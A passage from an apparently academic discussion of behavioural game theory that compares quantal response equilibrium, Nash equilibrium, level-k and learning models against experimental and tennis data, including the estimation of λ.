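Learning rules also have hidden parts, such as players' initial beliefs, and can lose testable content in the same way as QRE. But some observations refute a rule whatever the initial beliefs were. Under fictitious play in Game 1, Row can play B only if Row gave R no initial weight and has never seen it, so playing B after seeing R refutes the rule. If we don't specify the rule, no record of play can refute learning, because a learning rule can be any recipe that turns past play into a next choice, and some rule produces each possible record.

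## Which concept best describes how people play?

QRE predicts people's choices better than Nash equilibrium in most experiments that compare the two. But other models often do as well or better, especially those that allow for shallow reasoning about the other player. People also choose actions that trembling-hand perfection rules out, particularly when the mistake costs them only a few cents.

### Games that people play once

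Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, paid students at the University of Virginia to play a series of games once each. For each game they found payoffs at which people played close to a Nash equilibrium, then showed that changing the payoffs moved play away from equilibrium.

One of the games is a form of Matching Pennies in which Row wants to match. Column earns 80 cents for a mismatch and 40 for a match. Row earns 40 cents for a mismatch, 80 for matching on Bottom and Right, and an amount that varied between versions for matching on Top and Left. Fifty people played each version, 25 in each role.

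| Row's payoff at (Top, Left) | Row played Top | Nash equilibrium | Column played Left | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 48% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 320 cents | 96% | 50% | 16% | 12.5% |
| 44 cents | 8% | 50% | 80% | 91% |

Row players chose an action more often when their own payoff from it rose. No mixed Nash equilibrium of these games allows this, but every regular QRE predicts it. Column players seem to have expected the shift, because they moved in the opposite direction.

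The size of the effect fits QRE less well. If both players have the same λ, Row plays Top at most about 85% of the time in any logit QRE of the 320-cent game. In the experiment, 24 of the 25 Rows chose Top. That could be chance, since 24 or more would choose Top about one time in eleven if the true rate were 85%.

Goeree and Holt also ran the traveller's dilemma, with claims from 180 to 300 cents. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to claim 180, whatever the bonus for the lower claim. When the bonus was 180 cents, nearly 80% of the 50 players claimed the minimum. When it was 5 cents, about the same share claimed the maximum, and the average claim was 280.

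Experience doesn't remove this effect. In an earlier experiment by Monica Capra, Goeree, Holt and others, players could claim from 80 to 200 and met a new partner in each of ten rounds. With a bonus of 5, the average claim rose from about 180 to 196 by the fifth round, then stayed near 190. With a bonus of 80, the average ended at 81. Logit QRE's predictions were close to the distribution of claims in the last five rounds.

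A third game, which David Kreps devised, is harder on both concepts. I have renamed Column's third action "Safe":

| | Left | Middle | Safe | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 200, 50 | 0, 45 | 10, 30 | 20, −250 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −250 | 10, −100 | 30, 30 | 50, 40 |

No Nash equilibrium includes Safe. If Row expected Safe, Row would play Bottom, and Column would then prefer Right. Yet about two thirds of Columns chose Safe. Their choice was sensible, because Safe is Column's best response whenever Row plays Top between about 3% and 90% of the time, and 68% of Rows played Top. Adding 300 cents to every payoff, so that nobody could lose money, barely changed the result.

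Regular QRE can explain why Safe was popular, but not why Left was more popular than Middle. Against Rows who play Top 68% of the time, Column loses 46 cents on average with Left and about 1 cent with Middle. Yet about a quarter of Columns chose Left, the worse action, and fewer than a tenth chose Middle. Columns also chose the worse action more often in the version without losses.

One explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, and a level-2 player does the same to level 1. In Kreps's game, a level-1 Column plays Safe, which earns 30, while every other action loses money on average against a random opponent. A level-1 Row plays Top, so a level-2 Column plays Left. Most Columns chose either Safe or Left.

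Goeree and Holt's evidence on equilibrium selection is more favorable to QRE. In their effort game, two players each choose a number from 110 to 170. Each earns the lower of the two numbers, minus a cost of c times their own number. When c is between 0 and 1, it is a strict Nash equilibrium, and therefore also trembling-hand perfect, for both players to choose the same number, whichever number it is. But players mostly chose 170 when c was 0.1 and 110 when c was 0.9.

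With only those two choices, a player who deviates alone loses 60(1 − c) at the high equilibrium and 60c at the low one, so the high one is risk-dominant when c is below 1/2. So people went to the equilibrium that the logit path would select in the two-choice game, while Nash equilibrium and perfection do not predict which one to expect.

### Choices that perfection forbids

Goeree and Holt tested two games with the structure of the market game, where perfection rules out the incumbent's weakly dominated threat to fight. Twenty-five pairs played each game. The first player chose between a safe option and a risky one that reduced the second player's earnings. If the first player chose the risky option, the second player could accept this or pay to punish the first player.

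When punishing cost 40 cents, 88% of first players took the risk, and none were punished. When punishing cost 2 cents, about a third of first players stayed safe, a third took the risk and were not punished, and a third took the risk and were punished. About half of the second players who had the chance to punish did so, which is far too often to count as a tremble.

Logit responses fit this pattern well. With payoffs in cents and λ = 0.1, a second player would punish 45% of the time when it cost 2 cents and 2% of the time when it cost 40. But as Goeree and Holt point out, the second players may instead have enjoyed getting even. If so, punishing was not dominated once we count that pleasure, and we can learn little about mistakes from the result.

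In another of their games, the risky choice raised the second player's earnings, so there was nothing to avenge. Punishing again cost 2 cents. Punishments were rarer, but a majority of first players still chose the safe option. When Goeree and Holt multiplied the other payoffs by five and kept the cost of punishing at 2 cents, 80% of first players chose the safe option, which is part of a Nash equilibrium but not of a perfect one.

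These first players allowed for other people's mistakes, much as Selten thought a careful player should. Trembling-hand perfection mispredicts their play because it considers only vanishingly rare mistakes. Someone who loses 2 cents by a mistake may make it often, and the first player has to take that into account.

People also turn down money. In a bargaining game with 30 pairs, the first player proposed a division of $5, and if the second player refused, only 50 cents remained to divide. The subgame perfect demand is $4.50. Of the 30 first players, 28 asked for less, so they offered more than the second player could get by refusing, but second players often refused anyway.

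### Predicting games that a model hasn't seen

Goeree and Holt chose their games to make a point, so their results don't show how often each concept fails. To find out, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) pooled ten earlier datasets in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*. The pooled data contain 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices.

In 82% of the games, somebody chose an action that has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. Taken literally, Nash equilibrium rules out such data. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that players choose at random with some probability and otherwise play the equilibrium. For games with several equilibria, they also recorded how well Nash equilibrium would perform if they could pick the best-fitting one after seeing the data.

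They compared this version of Nash equilibrium with five models of behaviour, including logit QRE, level-k and quantal level-k. In quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson introduced in 1994, players reason one or two steps ahead, as in level-k, but respond with logit noise, as in QRE.

To measure success, they split the games into ten parts, estimated each model's parameters on nine of them, and calculated the probability the model assigned to the choices players made in the tenth. They did this for each part in turn and repeated the whole procedure ten times with new splits. Each score therefore measures how well a model predicts games that were not used to estimate its parameters.

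Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the ten datasets. One of those two came from an unusual group of players, advanced students of finance and accounting. QRE predicted better than level-k on five datasets and worse on five others, including the pooled data. Quantal level-k was the best model overall.

QRE and level-k each relax one assumption of Nash equilibrium. QRE players have correct expectations but make errors, while level-k players have wrong expectations but mostly choose best responses to them. The success of the combined model suggests that people both have wrong expectations and make errors, at least the first time they play a game, before they can learn what others do.

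The parameters can't be taken too literally, though. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that the estimates for quantal level-k didn't make sense as descriptions of how people reason, and they recommend a simpler variant that predicts better with fewer parameters. They also estimated the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy model at between 0.51 and 0.59, while the model's inventors had suggested 1.5. In this model, an average that low means that more than half of all people choose completely at random. I suspect the estimate reflects errors by people who do reason, because random players are the model's only source of mistakes.

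Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They generated 1,208 two-by-two games and had people play both roles, which gave 2,416 decision problems. The 4,673 participants each played 20 games against changing opponents, with no feedback between games, and made 93,460 choices in all.

Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the choices and used its accuracy as an upper benchmark. A model's completeness is its improvement on random guessing as a share of the network's improvement. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, while a model of risk-averse level-1 players with logit noise scored 82%. These players respond, imperfectly, as if their opponent chose at random, ignoring the opponent's incentives.

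The largest gain after that came from letting the amount of noise differ between games. Completeness rose to 96% with level-2 players when a neural network set both their noise and their beliefs about the other player's noise for each game. Noise was higher in games that Zhu and colleagues classed as complex, for example because they need more steps of reasoning or involve awkward trade-offs between the actions. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 people, players took longer over the complex games and were less sure they had chosen well, although both correlations were modest, at about 0.23.

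This is a problem for QRE in its usual form, where λ is a single number that describes the player. If λ depends on the game, an estimate from one game is less useful for predicting play in the next.

The study is less informative about QRE's other assumption, that players' expectations are correct, because QRE isn't a special case of any of the models above. Zhu and colleagues also left out every game without an equilibrium in pure strategies, including matching pennies and similar games, where QRE has had its best-known successes. The bonus was at most 50 cents, so people may have had little reason to think hard.

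### Two hundred rounds of the same game

Nash's mass-action argument concerns people with plenty of experience, so first attempts don't test it fairly. In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, Selten and Chmura (2008) divided 864 students in Bonn, mostly of economics or law, into 108 groups of eight. Each group played one game for 200 rounds, with four people always in each role and random pairing in every round. The study used 12 games, each with a single, mixed equilibrium.

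They compared Nash equilibrium and QRE with three other concepts:

- In action-sampling equilibrium, players remember seven of the other side's past actions and choose a best response to that sample.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, they try each action six times and choose the one that earned more in total.
- In impulse balance equilibrium, a player who could have earned more with the other action feels an impulse to switch, in proportion to the missed payoff, and losses count double. Play is in balance when the impulses in both directions are equal.

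Each of these describes where some simple kind of learner might settle. Selten and Chmura measured fit by the squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies. They reported that impulse balance fit best, followed by the two sampling concepts, then QRE, and last Nash equilibrium.

This is one of their games:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

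In Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up 9% of the time and Column plays Left 91%. The players chose Up 8% of the time and Left only 69%.

Column lost almost nothing by departing from equilibrium, even though the departure looks large. Given how Rows played, Left earned Column 8.92 points on average and Right earned 8.79. Playing Right 31% of the time therefore cost Column 0.04 points a round, or about 13 euro cents over the session, in which a typical player took home 24 euros. So 200 rounds of play far from the equilibrium frequencies are not necessarily evidence that anyone made a serious mistake.

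Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data and found computational errors in the 2008 paper that invalidated its ranking. After the corrections, Nash equilibrium still fitted worst, but the other four concepts did about equally well. In the 2008 paper, QRE's predictions were very close to Nash equilibrium's, with Left at 88% in the game above. With λ = 1.23, a later estimate for this game, QRE predicts that Column plays Left 67% of the time and Row plays Up 4% of the time, which is much closer to what people did.

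Brunner and colleagues also argued that impulse balance succeeded because it gives losses double weight. When they added loss aversion to the other concepts, those concepts fitted data from earlier experiments better than impulse balance did.

Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, accepted the corrections but not the whole conclusion. Using a different statistical test, they found that all four alternatives fit better than Nash equilibrium, and that the two sampling concepts fit better than QRE over the 12 games together. No comparison favoured QRE over any of the three newer concepts. They also found that adding loss aversion made Nash equilibrium and both sampling concepts fit the 2008 data worse, so they doubt that the result from the other experiments holds in general.

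Both sides therefore agree about Nash equilibrium, and their dispute over the other concepts is about small differences. Every concept except impulse balance fitted slightly better in the second hundred rounds than in the first, but Selten and Chmura didn't think the data showed that play was converging to any one of them.

### Estimating λ

QRE makes no definite prediction until someone supplies λ, and researchers nearly always estimate λ from the data they want to explain. The standard method is maximum likelihood. For each λ, we compute the QRE and how probable the observed choices would be if people played it. We then keep the λ that makes those choices most probable.

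Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, compare this with a popular shortcut. Computing the QRE of a large game can be slow because each player's probabilities depend on everyone else's. The shortcut instead takes the observed frequencies as the players' expectations, calculates what each action would earn against them, and finds the λ whose logit responses best match the choices. If the observed play is exactly a QRE, the two methods give the same λ.

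Real data are never exactly a QRE. Bland and Turocy applied both methods to Ochs's experiment, the asymmetric matching pennies game in which Row earns 4 at Up and Left. They measured payoffs in the rescaled units that McKelvey and Palfrey had used in 1995:

| Rounds | Row played Up | Column played Left | λ from the full QRE | λ from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
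| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 0 |

For the last four rounds, one method concludes that people had reached Nash equilibrium and the other that they were choosing at random.

Column played Left more than 20% of the time, so Up was better for Row, but Row played Up less than half the time. That made Left better for Column, who mostly played Right. Because both players chose their worse action more often, no positive λ can improve on random choice when we hold the payoffs fixed. The full method is limited to the game's QREs, and the Nash equilibrium at the end of the curve is the one closest to the data.

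Even when the methods agree, a good fit is weak evidence for QRE. In a game with only one Nash equilibrium, QRE approaches it as λ grows, so a researcher who picks λ after seeing the data can always make QRE fit at least as well as Nash, even if QRE is the wrong theory. Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can fit any behaviour in a single game if we also leave the distribution of errors open.

A fairer test is to choose λ on some data and predict other data. We can do this with Ochs's rounds, using the full method's estimates and measuring squared distance as Selten and Chmura did:

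| Prediction | Distance from QRE, using λ from the previous block | Distance from Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 17–32 | 0.002 | 0.043 |
| Rounds 33–48 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Rounds 49–52 | 0.026 | 0.009 |

QRE wins the first two comparisons and loses the third, which is based on only four rounds. I find these results more persuasive than the original fits because QRE could have lost all three.

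Applying an estimate of λ from one experiment to another is harder. The value of λ depends on the units of payoff, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to convert all their games to expected cents before they could estimate a common value. Selten and colleagues note that the estimates in Brunner and colleagues' paper run from 0 to 3.62 across sets of two-by-two games. They ask what we learn about behaviour from a parameter that varies so much between such simple games.

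That complaint seems to me fair against claims that λ measures how rational somebody is. It is weaker against QRE's predictions of direction, such as the own-payoff effect, which hold at any λ above zero.

### Tennis players

Professional athletes have practised one game for most of their lives and play it with a lot of money at stake, whereas laboratory subjects play a game they have just met for a few dollars. In tennis, a server can aim to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to anticipate which. In a mixed equilibrium, the server must win the point equally often with both kinds of serve, because otherwise the server could win more points by using the more successful one more often.

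*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) tested equilibrium play using serves from championship tennis matches. The servers' win rates were consistent with equilibrium, but their sequences of serves were not, because they switched direction more often than they would have by chance. A receiver who noticed could have exploited this. Selten and Chmura suggest that people who face the same opponent repeatedly may play closer to equilibrium than the randomly paired students in their own experiment, because they worry more about being predictable.

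In 2023 Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders repeated the test with nearly half a million serves from about 3,000 matches. Men's win rates were very close to the prediction, and women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players conformed to it better than lower-ranked ones, as we would expect if people learn to play equilibrium.

Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong disagree in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, where they look at the chance of winning the whole service game instead of a single point and include serves aimed at the receiver's body. In equilibrium, every serving strategy a player might use gives the same chance of winning the game, and they reject this hypothesis. They also calculate each server's best response to how receivers actually play, and find that most of the elite servers they studied could win noticeably more service games by changing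 their mix of serves.

QRE is hard to test with tennis data. In a regular QRE, a server who aims left 60% of the time must win more often when serving left. Equal win rates with unequal frequencies would count against it, but if experts respond very precisely to payoffs, the difference in win rates could be too small to detect even in a large sample. These data are useful for testing whether the players are near a Nash equilibrium, but much less useful for testing whether their remaining errors follow the logit formula.

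### Do people avoid the equilibria that learning rules avoid?

Most learning rules move away from certain mixed equilibria. If people learn in a similar way, their play in experiments should stay away from those equilibria too, even in games with no other equilibrium.

Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins tested this in 2010 with two versions of rock, paper, scissors that had a fourth action, called Dumb. In the only Nash equilibrium of each game, people play Dumb half the time. That equilibrium is stable under learning in one game and unstable in the other.

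When the equilibrium is unstable, learning rules like fictitious play end up cycling through rock, paper and scissors, as in Shapley's game. The fourth strategy, Dumb, is never the best response along that cycle, so learners should stop using it. Nash equilibrium predicts Dumb half the time in both games, while learning theory predicts it half the time in the stable game and never in the unstable one.

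The experimenters also varied how much money was at stake. Higher payoffs act like a higher λ, so they should make learners more likely to leave the unstable equilibrium.

People played Dumb less often, and were further from Nash equilibrium, in the unstable game with high payoffs than in any other treatment. Learning theory predicts the most instability in that treatment, so the difference was in the expected direction. But it was smaller than expected, because people still played Dumb at a rate well above zero, the rate the theory predicts.

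In 2014 the same three economists published an experiment that used new software to observe the cycles directly. Groups of eight people played versions of rock, paper, scissors, each against the whole group at once, while a coloured display showed them which choices were currently profitable. When people could adjust their choices continuously but only slowly, the group's mix of actions went round in clear cycles, with the direction, size and speed that standard learning models predict. When they could change instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. When everyone chose simultaneously in separate rounds, as in most earlier experiments, the cycles were weak or absent.

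Average play over a whole session was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, even where players were cycling around it. An experimenter who recorded only the averages could have concluded that people had learned the equilibrium, when at most moments they were playing something else.
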